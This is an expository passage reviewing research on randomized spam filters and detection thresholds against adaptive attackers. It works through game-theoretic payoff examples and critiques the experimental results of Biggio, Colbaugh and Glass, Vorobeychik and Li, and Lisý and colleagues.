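If the spammer undervalues altering a message, some messages stay unaltered when a small change would have delivered them. Overvaluing it leads the spammer to make changes that can backfire. Suppose filter A would accept a message as it stands, but the operator runs filter B nine times out of ten and A the rest of the time. The spammer adds words that lower the score under B and raise it under A. When the operator runs A, the spammer has spent effort adding words that get the message caught.

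The spammer isn't reasoning badly. Over all possible draws, the two kinds of error cancel and the estimate is exactly right on average. The spammer loses because one version of the message has to serve against every filter. If u(x′, c) is the payoff from sending x′ when the operator runs filter c, then

average over c of [max over x′ of u(x′, c)] ≥ max over x′ of [average over c of u(x′, c)]

The left side is the spammer's average payoff when the spammer learns the draw before choosing a version, and the right side is the best average payoff when the spammer must choose first. The left side is at least as large because a spammer who knows that the filter is c can always send the version an uninformed spammer would send, or a better one. The two sides are equal only if a single version is a best response to every filter the operator might draw.

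Biggio and colleagues argued from the two kinds of error and didn't write the inequality in this form. The inequality compares a hidden draw with one the spammer can see. It doesn't imply that a hidden draw beats always running the best single filter.

### Two boundaries

Their worked example has one spam message and two equally likely boundaries, one lenient and one strict. The spammer gains 5 if the message is delivered, but loses 3 by altering it enough to pass the lenient boundary or 6 by altering it enough to pass the strict one. A message that passes the strict boundary also passes the lenient one. The table gives the spammer's payoffs.

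| | Lenient boundary in use | Strict boundary in use | Hidden draw, 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the message alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the change that costs 3 | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Make the change that costs 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A spammer who knows the draw changes the message only against the lenient boundary, earning 2 there and 0 against the strict one. That averages 1, and the message gets through half the time. A spammer who doesn't know the draw can do no better than leave the message alone, which earns 0 and never gets it through.

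The middle column shows that the strict boundary would also have stopped this message every time if the operator had always used it openly. Against this spammer, the 50/50 draw therefore catches no more than the strict boundary alone, but it flags less legitimate mail because it uses the lenient boundary half the time.

### How often the strict boundary has to be used

The example doesn't need an even split. If the operator uses the strict boundary with probability s, the change that costs 3 succeeds with probability 1 − s, and it loses money when

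5(1 − s) − 3 < 0, so s > 0.4.

The change that costs 6 is never profitable, because delivery is worth only 5. An operator who uses the strict boundary slightly more than 40% of the time therefore makes every disguise of this message unprofitable. At exactly 40%, the spammer breaks even and may or may not disguise it.

Suppose the lenient boundary flags 0.2% of legitimate mail and the strict one 0.7% (invented figures). The 40% mixture flags only 0.4% and deters the spammer as well as always using the strict boundary. In general, deterrence requires using the strict boundary at least 1 − W/G of the time, where W is the cost of passing the lenient one. Biggio and colleagues didn't calculate this threshold, but it follows from their numbers and is probably the example's best argument for randomizing.

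The 40% figure applies to one message. A message closer to the lenient boundary might need a change that costs only 1, and the operator would then have to use the strict boundary 80% of the time to make that change unprofitable. Passing the strict boundary must also cost more than delivery is worth. If delivery were worth 10 instead of 5, the spammer would pay the 6 and get through every time.

Sending repeated copies weakens the deterrent, as it did with the two filters. If the boundary is drawn afresh for each message, a spammer who pays 3 once and sends two copies to the same person gets at least one through with probability 1 − s². To deter that spammer, the filter has to use the strict boundary more than 63% of the time, or 74% if the spammer sends three copies.

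Biggio and colleagues anticipated the objection that real spammers rarely know a filter completely and so already face something like a hidden draw. They replied that the operator can still gain by making the filter more random, but this isn't always true, even in their own example. An operator who always uses the strict boundary stops the message. Using the lenient boundary 80% of the time makes the filter more random, but the spammer then gains 5 × 0.8 − 3 = 1 by changing the message just enough to pass the lenient boundary, and four copies in five arrive. The inequality applies when only the spammer's knowledge changes and the filters and their probabilities stay fixed, so it doesn't support adding weaker filters to the draw. Biggio and colleagues did warn that too much randomization could select a poor classifier and cancel the advantage.

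### One hundred sets of weights

SpamAssassin suited the experiment because users can replace its default points with their own. Biggio and colleagues ran it on the TREC 2007 collection, a public benchmark of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages from a single mail server. They trained SpamAssassin's built-in naive Bayes component on the first 10,000 messages in order of arrival.

They used the next 10,000 messages to make 100 different filters. For each filter, they drew 1,000 of these messages at random with replacement (bootstrapping) and recorded the scores that SpamAssassin's 619 rules gave them. They then trained a support vector machine on the scores, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The training treated a false positive as 100 times as bad as a false negative. Each run gave a different set of weights for the rules. The operator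 uses one of the 100 sets, chosen uniformly at random, and the last 55,419 messages form the test set.

The sample size of 1,000 was a compromise between the accuracy of each filter and the spammer's uncertainty. Larger samples would make each filter more accurate, but would also make the filters more alike.

Rewriting thousands of messages to get round 619 rules wasn't feasible, so they simulated the spammer. The simulated spammer can lower the score of any rule, at a cost equal to the number of points removed, and gains 5 for each spam message delivered. A spammer who knows the draw looks for the cheapest reduction that gets past that one set of weights. A spammer who knows only the distribution chooses the reduction that maximizes

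5 × (share of the 100 sets that accept the message) − points removed.

Most of the rules either apply or don't, so Biggio and colleagues could search all the combinations.

An invented example shows why the draw matters to the spammer. Suppose two rules apply to a message, each worth 2 points by default. One set of weights triples the first rule's weight and halves the second's, and another does the reverse. The message scores 7 under either set, against a threshold of 5. Delivery is worth 5 to the spammer, and evading each rule reduces the gain by 2. A spammer who knows the draw evades only the rule with the tripled weight, for a net gain of 3. A spammer who doesn't know it can evade one rule and succeed half the time, for an average net gain of 0.5, or evade both and always succeed, for a net gain of 1. Hiding the draw cuts the spammer's best net gain from 3 to 1, although the message still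 gets through. If delivery were worth only 3.5, a spammer who didn't know the draw would give up.

The results were as follows.

| Filter and spammer | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Default SpamAssassin, no attack | 9.78% | 0.15% |
| Drawn weights, no attack | 0.97% | 0.69% |
| Drawn weights, spammer knows the draw | 19.55% | 0.69% |
| Drawn weights, spammer knows only the distribution | 11.21% | 0.69% |

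The figures for drawn weights are averages over the 100 sets. An informed spammer raises the share of missed spam from about 1% to nearly 20%. Hiding the drawn weights lowers it to 11.21%, reversing a little under half of the increase. The last column doesn't change under attack because the spammer can't alter legitimate mail.

### How strong the evidence is

Hiding the draw from the spammer cut missed spam by 8 percentage points. The size of that drop is the useful finding, because its direction was certain in advance. An uninformed spammer uses a disguise only if its cost is at most 5 times its chance of delivery, and therefore at most 5, since otherwise leaving the message alone would be better. A spammer who knew that the drawn filter accepts that disguise would use it or one with a lower cost. Apart from ties, any message that gets past a filter when the spammer is uninformed would also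 get past it if the spammer were informed, so hiding the draw can't increase missed spam.

The comparison with a disclosed draw also favours randomizing. Biggio and colleagues reported the average over the 100 sets when the spammer knows the weights, but not the result for the best set. The average was 19.55% of spam missed, with a standard deviation of 2.56 points, so a set would have to be more than three standard deviations below average to match the hidden draw's 11.21%. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, probably none of the 100 did that well. But the operator could also have used one filter trained on all 10,000 messages, or one with the average of the 100 sets of weights, and they reported results for neither.

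The same omissions make it impossible to tell how much accuracy is lost by randomizing. The randomized filter should be compared with the best single filter available, and default SpamAssassin is a poor substitute. It has fewer false positives but misses far more spam, and nobody fitted its weights to this server's mail. The extra 0.54 points of false positives therefore combine the effect of drawing weights at random with the effects of changing the weights and the balance between false positives and missed spam.

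A later experiment by the same three researchers allows a rough comparison. In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks* (2009), Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained single support vector machines on SpamAssassin's rules, using the same second batch of 10,000 messages, and tested them on the same last 55,419. On average, these flagged 0.61% of legitimate mail and missed 3.63% of spam. They set the operating point differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the 100 small-sample filters were much worse on ordinary mail.

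Biggio and colleagues also reported payoffs for both players, but the spammer's payoffs leave out the cost of the disguises, which should have been subtracted. In every row the spammer's payoff equals five times the false negative rate (5 × 11.21% gives the reported 0.56). The inequality concerns earnings after costs, so the reported payoffs don't test it.

The filter's payoffs can't be right either. A correct label earns 1 and every mistake loses something, so the average can't exceed 1. Yet the reported values for the drawn weights are 1.67 with no attack, 1.30 when the spammer knows the draw and 1.46 when the spammer doesn't. All three match the formula

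1 − 2 × (false negative rate) + 100 × (false positive rate)

to within rounding, while the 0.65 for default SpamAssassin matches the same formula with a minus sign before the 100. It looks as if the penalty for false positives went in with the wrong sign for the drawn weights. With the sign corrected, the three values become 0.29, −0.08 and 0.09. Their order stays the same, but default SpamAssassin without an attack moves from last place to first.

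The formula also applies each error rate to all the mail. Weighting the two rates by the collection's mix, about two thirds spam, gives default SpamAssassin a payoff of 0.82 under the stated gains. The drawn weights get 0.75 without an attack, 0.51 against an informed spammer and 0.62 against an uninformed one. By the experiment's payoffs, then, an operator who expects no attack would do better to keep the default weights.

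An operator who does expect an attack needs to know what share of spam the default weights miss when the spammer knows them, but Biggio and colleagues didn't report it. On the weighted scale, the hidden draw beats the default weights only if that share is above about 25%. It may well be, because with a gain of 5 and a cost of 1 per point, the spammer can profitably disguise any message that scores less than 10, twice the default threshold.

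All these numbers depend on the simulated spammer. Biggio and colleagues thought their set-up was pessimistic for the filter, because real spammers can only estimate the distribution and can't optimize their disguises against the test messages. The simulated spammer could also lower any rule's score at will, which isn't always possible with real mail. But it never sends trial messages to probe the filter. If the operator kept the same set of weights, such probing would move the relevant figure from 11.21% back towards 19.55%.

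Basing the cost of a disguise on a rule's points is also a guess. The points show how strongly the rule indicates spam, which may have little to do with how hard the rule is to avoid. Putting a subject line in lower case takes no effort, while removing the link to the shop defeats the purpose of the advertisement, yet the two rules could carry similar scores. Biggio and colleagues defended the assumption as reasonable in the absence of better information. A different cost scale, or a gain other than 5, would change how many messages are worth disguising and therefore both attack figures.

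### From random draws to fixed ensembles

After 2008 the same researchers mostly studied voting ensembles and other fixed combinations. *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) first examined what happens when an operator keeps adding rules. The researchers split SpamAssassin's 619 rules into six groups and switched the groups on one after another, with the same simulated spammer as before. The added rules caught most of the spam that had evaded the previous version, until the spammer adjusted. Each adjustment took more effort than the last, because the extra rules raised the scores that the spammer had to bring down, and disguising some messages was no longer worthwhile.

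Biggio and colleagues then split the rules among several classifiers and flagged a message if any one of them did. In their conference paper on multiple classifier systems, they measured the effect as hardness of evasion, the average minimum number of features a spammer must change to get a message through.

| Filter | Features to change | Legitimate mail flagged | Spam missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
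| Single filter | 1.37 | 0.61% | 3.63% |
| 3 classifiers | 3.01 | 0.62% | 5.20% |
| 10 classifiers | 3.25 | 0.97% | 5.69% |

The single filter's score of 1.37 means that a spammer who knew the weights could usually get a message through by changing the outcome of one or two of several hundred rules. The combinations roughly doubled the number of changes needed, but they made more mistakes on ordinary mail. In the 2009 chapter, Biggio and colleagues found that if the spammer could neutralize one rule in each message, a single filter missed about 70% of the spam, while the combinations missed about 35% to 45%.

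Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, offered an explanation for this weakness. Only nine of SpamAssassin's rules, the ones based on its text classifier's output, separate spam from legitimate mail very well. A learning algorithm puts most of the weight on them, and a spammer who knows this attacks them first. On a scale from 0, where one rule has all the weight, to 1, where all rules have equal weight, the weights learned by their support vector machine scored 0.147. The default weights, which SpamAssassin's developers adjust by hand, scored 0.601.

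The default weights sorted ordinary mail slightly worse than the learned ones but held up much better against a spammer who knew the weights and changed the most important rules first. The missing figure in the 2008 experiment therefore matters more, because the hidden draw may have beaten 100 fragile filters but not SpamAssassin's sturdier default. This evidence is indirect, since the 2010 attack limited how many rules the spammer could change and set no penalty based on points.

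The 2010 experiments also used randomness, but only during training. Bagging trains each classifier on its own bootstrap sample, much as in 2008, while the random subspace method trains each on only a random selection of the rules. The operator then combines the classifiers into one fixed linear filter. On SpamAssassin's rules, bagging produced filters about as fragile as a single classifier. Random subspaces usually spread the weight more evenly, and some of these filters matched or beat the default weights under heavy attack.

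The 2008 draw probably had the same weakness as bagging. Filters trained on different samples of messages but the same rules are likely to rely on the same nine rules, in which case a disguise that works against one works against many. A draw among filters trained on different rules might have been harder to evade, but Biggio and colleagues didn't test one.

They later wrote that the model of Dalvi and colleagues is "based on unrealistic assumptions", so their own 2008 results with it "did not provide clear-cut conclusions". Biggio and Roli returned to random classifiers in *Randomized Prediction Games* (2016), written with Rota Bulò, Pelillo and colleagues.

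## 2012 to 2014: how often to use each of two classifiers

In the 2008 experiment, the operator drew each of the 100 sets of SpamAssassin weights with the same probability, but the experiment gave no reason to think equal probabilities were best. Between 2012 and 2014, two teams studied how often to use each classifier. Neither confirmed the natural guess that the more accurate classifier should usually just be used somewhat more often.

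### The case for equal use

Colbaugh and Glass (2012) collected papers from a project at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats*. In one paper, *Predictive Defense Against Evolving Adversaries*, they proposed dividing the features at random into subsets, training one classifier on each, and switching between the classifiers at random while the system runs. The 2008 experiment hadn't tested choosing at random among filters trained on different features.

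Colbaugh and Glass tested this on e-mail from 1999 to 2006. They compressed more than 250,000 word counts into 20 numerical features and trained on 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages. The fixed filter used all 20 features, and the random one switched between two filters with 10 features each. A simulated attacker shifted the features of every spam message by the same amounts, choosing the shift that caused the most errors. Large shifts carried a penalty, because spam must still convey its message.

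| Filter | Accuracy on unaltered mail | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed filter, 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Random switching, two filters with 10 features each | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Random switching lowers accuracy by 2.2 points on unaltered mail and raises it by 20.7 points under attack. An operator who cares equally about all mistakes should therefore switch at random if attacks are under way more than about a tenth of the time. But Colbaugh and Glass reported no results for either small filter on its own, or for the two combined by a vote. The small filters may have been harder to attack than the large one, in which case some of the gain did not come from randomness.

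Colbaugh and Glass argued for equal use in a companion paper, *Predictability-Oriented Defense Against Adaptive Adversaries*. Their argument covers any number of classifiers. It assumes that every classifier works well before attackers have reverse engineered it, and that reverse engineering makes every classifier much worse. They concluded that the operator should then pick each new classifier uniformly at random, whichever one was running before.

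They modelled the contest as a repeated game in which the defender knows which classifier is running and the attackers have to infer it from its decisions. Any pattern in the schedule helps the attackers guess, and the schedule that leaves them most uncertain gives every classifier the same chance at every switch, even if some are more accurate than others. If the defender favours an especially accurate classifier, attackers get more chances to study it, and in the long run it does worse than the rest.

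The full proof is in a separate technical report. Its conditions must be stricter than this summary suggests, because filters A and B from the earlier example could satisfy both assumptions, yet their best mixture was 60/40. Each filter caught a different share of the copies written to evade the other. Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, later stated more cautiously that equal use is optimal if attackers adapt well or if the classifiers are all equally good, and nearly optimal as these conditions weaken.

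The companion paper also tested the result, using naive Bayes filters and attacks of increasing strength. When the attack was as strong as the strongest one in the real spam collection, random switching classified about 90% of messages correctly and a fixed filter about 65%. At one and a half times that strength, random switching classified about 80% correctly and a fixed filter about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the more accurate of the two filters two thirds of the time did worse than using both equally, particularly against strong attacks.

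A similar test on network connections gave an even larger gap. The fixed classifier fell to 50%, while the random pair never went below 90%.

The fixed filter in the spam test was an ordinary naive Bayes filter, which is a weak baseline. In the same paper, Colbaugh and Glass trained a different fixed filter on data they had altered to imitate the attacker's likely next move. It lost almost no accuracy over four years of real spam without retraining. They didn't compare this filter with the random pair.

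Winterrose, Carter and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses*, found a case where using every option equally often isn't always best. Their defender switches between five operating systems, and an attack program written for one system works on another with a probability equal to the similarity of their code. Four of the systems are versions of Linux, with similarities between 0.59 and 0.87. The fifth, FreeBSD, has a similarity below 0.04 to each of the others. The attacker earns something only after three successes in a row.

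In short contests, a fixed rotation between two Linux systems and FreeBSD did better than a uniform random choice among all five systems, because it kept interrupting the attacker. In long contests the rotation lost its advantage as attackers learned to concentrate on FreeBSD. Four of the five systems share most of their code, so choosing uniformly among them adds much less variety than the number of systems suggests.

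### Disagreement and what the attacker can learn

Vorobeychik and Li measured the difference between two classifiers by their disagreement Δ, the share of inputs they label differently. The classifiers can have different clean errors, ε₁ for the weaker one and ε₂ for the better one. For each input, the operator makes a new random draw, choosing the weaker classifier with probability p.

In a made-up example, the weaker classifier has a clean error of 4%, the better one has a clean error of 2%, and they disagree on 5% of inputs. When two classifiers give different labels, exactly one of them is wrong. These three numbers therefore fix what happens to 1,000 ordinary messages:

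| | Better classifier right | Better classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker classifier right | 945 | 15 |
| Weaker classifier wrong | 35 | 5 |

The table also shows why Δ is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Every disagreement is a mistake by one of the two classifiers, so accurate classifiers can't disagree often.

The attacker sees a long list of messages with the labels that the random filter gave them, and looks for the single rule that best predicts those labels. Where the two classifiers agree, the label is certain and the attacker can learn it. Where they disagree, the weaker classifier's label appears with probability p and the better one's with probability 1 − p. The best prediction is the more common label, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). So the attacker's learning error is

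Δ × min(p, 1 − p).

The attacker achieves this by copying whichever classifier the operator uses more often. The error is largest at p = ½, where it equals Δ/2. In the example this is 2.5%, so the attacker's copy predicts at least 97.5% of the filter's decisions, whatever p the operator chooses.

The formula is exact only for two classifiers. Suppose three classifiers each disagree with the other two on a separate 3% of inputs, and the operator picks each at random a third of the time. An attacker who copies one of them mispredicts the label 4% of the time, but could reduce that to 3% by predicting the majority label, even though the majority rule isn't one of the three classifiers.

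Vorobeychik and Li then let the operator trade the attacker's learning error against the filter's own clean error. With a weight β between 0 and 1 on misleading the attacker, the operator chooses p to maximize

β × Δ × min(p, 1 − p) − (1 − β) × (pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂).

As p rises from 0 to ½, the first term grows by βΔ per unit of p and the second costs (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂) per unit. Both rates are constant, so if it's worth using the weaker classifier at all, it's worth going all the way to ½. Beyond ½ the attacker's error shrinks and the clean error keeps rising, so the operator never goes further. The best policy is an even split if

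βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂)

and the better classifier alone if the inequality is reversed. In the example, 0.05β > 0.02(1 − β) gives β > 0.29.

Vorobeychik and Li found this surprising because they expected the split to shift gradually towards the better classifier as its advantage grew. Here the advantage determines whether to randomize but does not affect the proportions. They also pointed out that the baseline model omits attacks, even though an attacker's mistakes in copying a filter help the operator only if they make attacks fail.

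### The Enron experiments

Vorobeychik and Li repeated their Enron experiment with a randomized filter. They split the features into two non-overlapping subsets, trained a classifier on each, and chose between them with equal probability. The simulated attacker again tried to copy the filter from its decisions. They ran the test once with naive Bayes classifiers and once with support vector machines.

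Randomizing made the filter harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the operator trained on more messages. Vorobeychik and Li attributed this to the classifiers disagreeing less. Classifiers trained on little data make many mistakes, and different ones from each other, while those trained on a lot of data are probably quite similar. The bound Δ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ supports this explanation, since disagreement must go to zero if both errors do.

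This experiment measured how well an attacker can copy the filter, which only indirectly indicates how much spam gets through. In the earlier Sandia experiment, each filter was trained on only 2,000 messages. The advantage of random switching might also have shrunk there with more training data, but Colbaugh and Glass didn't vary the amount.

### Targeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific input that the filter will get wrong, usually a malicious message that it will accept. Vorobeychik and Li assumed that the attacker tailors this input to one of the two classifiers. If the operator draws that classifier, the attack always succeeds. If the operator draws the other one, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ, the rate at which the two classifiers agree.

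An attack on the weaker classifier therefore succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − p)Δ,

and an attack on the better one with probability

(1 − p) + p(1 − Δ) = 1 − pΔ.

The attacker does best by attacking whichever classifier the operator uses more, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ × min(p, 1 − p). The operator minimizes this probability at p = ½, where it equals 1 − Δ/2. An attacker who just attacks the rule that best fits the filter's past decisions chooses the same classifier as one trying to do the most damage.

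This result doesn't depend on the clean errors, since a targeted attacker always finds an input that the chosen classifier gets wrong. In the example, an even split lowers the attacker's success rate from 100% to 97.5% but raises the clean error from 2% to 3%, which the targeted model doesn't account for. The split is worthwhile only if targeted attacks are very common or very damaging.

The baseline model can put a number on that. Suppose a share β of all inputs are targeted attacks and the rest are ordinary. The filter's overall error is then

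β × (1 − Δ × min(p, 1 − p)) + (1 − β) × (pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂),

which is β minus the quantity that the operator maximized before. So the best policy is the same, and the threshold of 0.29 now has a concrete meaning. If all errors are equally bad, the even split is worthwhile only when more than 29% of everything the filter sees is a targeted attack. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, or one message in 250. Even then, 39 out of 40 attacks get through.

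Using two classifiers that disagree more would stop more attacks but mislabel more ordinary mail. Since Δ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂, the even split's clean error is at least Δ/2, which is also how much it lowers the attacker's success. To stop a quarter of targeted attacks, the operator would need Δ = 50%, and the filter would mislabel at least a quarter of ordinary mail. Vorobeychik and Li noted the odd implication that better classifiers do worse after a targeted attack. They took this as a sign that targeted attacks alone are too narrow a model, not as a reason to use bad classifiers.

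But the odd implication depends on treating the rate of agreement on ordinary inputs as the chance that an attack on one classifier also fools the other. This assumption is questionable because attackers choose unusual inputs. Two filters that agree on almost all ordinary mail may disagree on most of the messages written to evade one of them, as filters A and B did in the earlier example.

If the better classifier catches a share c₂ of the messages written to evade the weaker one, and the weaker one catches a share c₁ of those written to evade the better one, the operator does best to equalize the two:

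pc₁ = (1 − p)c₂, so p = c₂/(c₁ + c₂).

With c₁ = c₂ = Δ, this is the even split. With catch rates of 0.6 and 0.9, it is the 60/40 mixture from the earlier example, which stops 36% of the attacks instead of 2.5%. Vorobeychik and Li mentioned their assumption in a footnote and said it made no difference to the analysis. It doesn't affect the even split as long as the two catch rates are equal, but it does affect the error 1 − Δ/2 and the conclusion that accurate classifiers are worse.

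The Sandia results suggest that the difference can be large. If the two small filters each ran half the time, their average clean error was 3.8%, so they disagreed on at most 7.6% of ordinary mail. If attacks transferred as often as the filters agreed on ordinary mail, an attack on one would have worked on the other at least 92% of the time, and switching would hardly have mattered. Under attack, the random pair had an error rate of 13.2%, compared with 33.9% for the single large filter. Either the attacks transferred much less often than agreement on ordinary mail would predict, or the small filters were individually harder to evade.

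### Indiscriminate attacks

An indiscriminate attacker can't pick one perfect input, and instead tampers with a broad class of inputs at once. A spammer who rewrites a template for a whole campaign might be an example. In the simplest version of Vorobeychik and Li's model, an attack on a classifier affects a share f of all inputs, and the filter gets every affected input wrong, whichever classifier the operator draws. The filter's error is

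f + (1 − f)(pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂).

The operator can't change the first term. The second is the clean error on the inputs the attack doesn't affect, and it's lowest when p = 0, so the operator should always use the better classifier. In the example, an attack that affects half the inputs leaves an error of 0.5 + 0.5 × 2% = 51% with the better classifier alone, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 3% = 51.5% with the even split.

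There are two exceptions. One arises when attacks on the better classifier affect more inputs than attacks on the weaker one, say f₂ against f₁, and the attacker simply goes after the classifier that best fits the filter's decisions. The operator can then use the weaker classifier as a decoy, running it just over half the time so that the attacker wastes the attack on it. This pays if

2(f₂ − f₁)/(1 − f₁) > (ε₁ − ε₂)/(1 − ε₂).

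Vorobeychik and Li expected f₁ and f₂ to be about equal in practice, so the operator would normally still use the better classifier alone. But the condition is easy to meet when the classifiers have similar clean errors. In the example, with f₂ = 50%, the decoy lowers the error once f₁ falls below about 49.5%. At f₁ = 49%, the even split has an error of 50.5%, against 51% for the better classifier alone.

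The decoy works only on an attacker who doesn't think about the consequences. An attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible would attack the better classifier whatever the operator did, because that attack affects more inputs. Against such an attacker, the operator should go back to always using the better classifier.

The other exception concerns an attacker who can partly tell which inputs are worth tampering with. Vorobeychik and Li allowed an attack to affect a larger share of the inputs that the attacked classifier gets right than of those it gets wrong. An attacker has no need to tamper with a message that the classifier already gets wrong.

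Suppose an attack on the better classifier spoils 90% of the 980 messages in the table that it gets right, or 882, and leaves alone the 20 that it already gets wrong. The better classifier then gets 882 + 20 = 902 of the 1,000 messages wrong. The weaker classifier also gets the 882 wrong, but it gets only 5 of the 20 wrong and about 3.5 of the remaining 98, for a total of about 890.5. The weaker classifier is therefore the better one to run under this attack.

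If the operator used only the weaker classifier, however, the attacker would switch to attacking it and cause 904 errors. The best mixture uses the weaker classifier 70% of the time, which gives about 894 errors whichever classifier the attacker targets. The weaker classifier gets the larger share, as filter A did in the earlier example.

But the benefit is small. Under attack, the mixture makes about 8 fewer errors per 1,000 messages than the better classifier alone, but on ordinary mail it makes 14 more. Randomizing is worthwhile only if attacks are under way nearly two thirds of the time. Against an attacker who wants to cause the most errors, randomizing is never worthwhile if the attack makes the targeted classifier misclassify less than about 57% of the messages it would otherwise get right.

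These numbers come from Vorobeychik and Li's general expression for each classifier's error under attack. Their formula for an attack on the better classifier doesn't match that expression because it subtracts one term too many, so it understates the harm of such an attack. The mistake affects the exact conditions they gave for this version of the model, but probably not their broad conclusion that an operator facing indiscriminate attacks will often do best to use the more accurate classifier alone.

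### Which model fits spam

Vorobeychik and Li thought that real attacks rarely fit either model neatly. In their view, spam tends to be indiscriminate, while spear phishing (fraudulent e-mail tailored to a particular victim) and malware written to steal a specific company's secrets are more targeted. They advised designers to decide which model is closer to their situation before choosing a policy.

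Vorobeychik and Li gave no data for this division, and spam is hard to place in it. A spammer who adds good words to a message is trying to evade a specific filter, as in a targeted attack, but sends thousands of copies. Almost none of the spammers in the earlier experiments would count as indiscriminate under the model, because they all chose changes that would get their messages through. If spam is closer to the targeted model than Vorobeychik and Li believed, the case for randomizing a spam filter depends mainly on how often a message written to evade one classifier also evades the other.

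### Attacks on both classifiers at once

The results for both kinds of attack also assume that the attacker targets only one of the two classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li assumed this partly to keep the mathematics manageable, and acknowledged that an attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible might do better by targeting both. They also noted that an attacker who knows the correct labels and what kinds of classifier the defender trains can look directly for an input that fools both, which would work whatever the value of p.

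In the example, both classifiers already get 5 ordinary messages in 1,000 wrong. If any of these are malicious messages that both accept, an attacker could start from one without reverse engineering anything. An indiscriminate attacker would gain little from so few messages, but a targeted attacker needs only one. So the even split helps least against a well-informed attacker with a single valuable target, the case where it is otherwise the best choice under the targeted model.

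Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, weakened the assumption further by treating the choice of an attack against a whole set of classifiers as a zero-sum game between the learner and the attacker. Their method repeatedly computes a best response to the current mixture of classifiers, then shifts weight towards the classifiers that the attack has not yet beaten. This produces a mixed strategy for the attacker. They found the method effective on image classification, with both linear classifiers and deep neural networks.

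An operator who can randomize easily could also use more than two classifiers. Li and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, considered very large sets of possible decisions, for which they had to compute the best probabilities numerically.

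## 2012 to 2021: random thresholds and random decision rules

Drawing at random among several filters requires training and running all of them. An operator with a single trained model can still be unpredictable by randomizing the decision made after the model scores a message, for example by drawing the spam threshold at random. Barreno and colleagues had suggested a randomly placed decision boundary in 2006. Between 2012 and 2021, several researchers worked out how to choose the probabilities, mostly for network intrusion and fraud detection, and their results apply only partly to spam.

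### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

A model that scores messages has an operating point for every threshold, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve connects these points. Its horizontal axis is the false positive rate, and its vertical axis is the true positive rate, the share of malicious inputs the filter catches. Lowering the threshold moves the filter up and to the right along the curve.

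The curve doesn't depend on how much of the mail is spam or how bad each kind of mistake is, so an operator can train the model once and choose a point on the curve later. Operators usually move along the curve until the benefit of catching a little more spam no longer exceeds the harm from the extra false alarms. At that point, the slope of the curve equals the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a missed spam message, each weighted by how common that kind of mail is.

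Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, argued that this method goes wrong when attackers can react. The method estimates the true positive rate from past attacks, but an attacker who knows the threshold can design a new attack that scores just below it. Their running example is an attacker who guesses passwords to break into a server. The operator must decide how many login attempts per second justify an inspection. A high limit gives the attacker a good chance of getting in, and a low one wastes the operator's time on users who have forgotten their passwords.

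In their game, the operator chooses the detector's threshold. The attacker also chooses a threshold, and launches the strongest attack that a detector with that threshold would miss. The detector catches the attack if the operator's threshold is lower than the attacker's. The stronger an undetected attack is, the more the attacker gains and the operator loses. A caught attacker receives a fixed penalty, and one who doesn't attack gains nothing. The operator also loses from false alarms and from undetected attacks by people who don't adapt to the detector.

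### Guessing passwords at a safe speed

An invented example shows how a random threshold helps. The operator can block addresses that make more than 50 login attempts a minute, or only those that make more than 100. The operator loses 1 unit a day to false alarms at the higher limit and 6 at the lower one. An attacker who stays within the limit gains 1 unit for every 10 attempts a minute, and the operator loses the same amount. An attacker who exceeds it does no damage and loses 2 units because the address is blocked.

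| | 100 guesses a minute | 50 guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100 | operator loses 11, attacker earns 10 | operator loses 6, attacker earns 5 |
| Limit of 50 | operator loses 6, attacker loses 2 | operator loses 11, attacker earns 5 |

If the operator fixes either limit and the attacker knows it, the attacker guesses at exactly that speed and the operator loses 11.

If the operator commits to using the lower limit with probability s, an attacker who guesses 100 times a minute earns 10(1 − s) − 2s on average, while one who guesses 50 times a minute always earns 5. The slower speed is better for the attacker when s is above 5/12. If the operator uses the lower limit 42% of the time, it loses 3.1 to false alarms and 5 to the slow attack. The total of 8.1 is about a quarter less than with either fixed limit.

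The detector doesn't catch this attacker, since 50 guesses a minute is within both limits. The operator gains only because the attack is weaker. The same happened in the Stackelberg solutions Lisý and colleagues computed, where the attacker always aimed at the lowest threshold in use.

If both players choose at the same time, the attacker can't rely on the slow attack. An operator who expected 50 guesses a minute would set the limit at 100 to reduce false alarms, and the attacker would then do better to speed up. In the Nash equilibrium the attacker uses each speed half the time, and the operator still uses the lower limit with probability 5/12 but now loses 8.5. In experiments with two thresholds, Lisý and colleagues likewise found that the two solutions often have the same probabilities but different costs for the operator.

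Committing first helps here, unlike in the two-filter game, because the penalty hurts the attacker without benefiting the operator. If a caught attacker lost nothing, the operator would lose 8.5 in either order of play.

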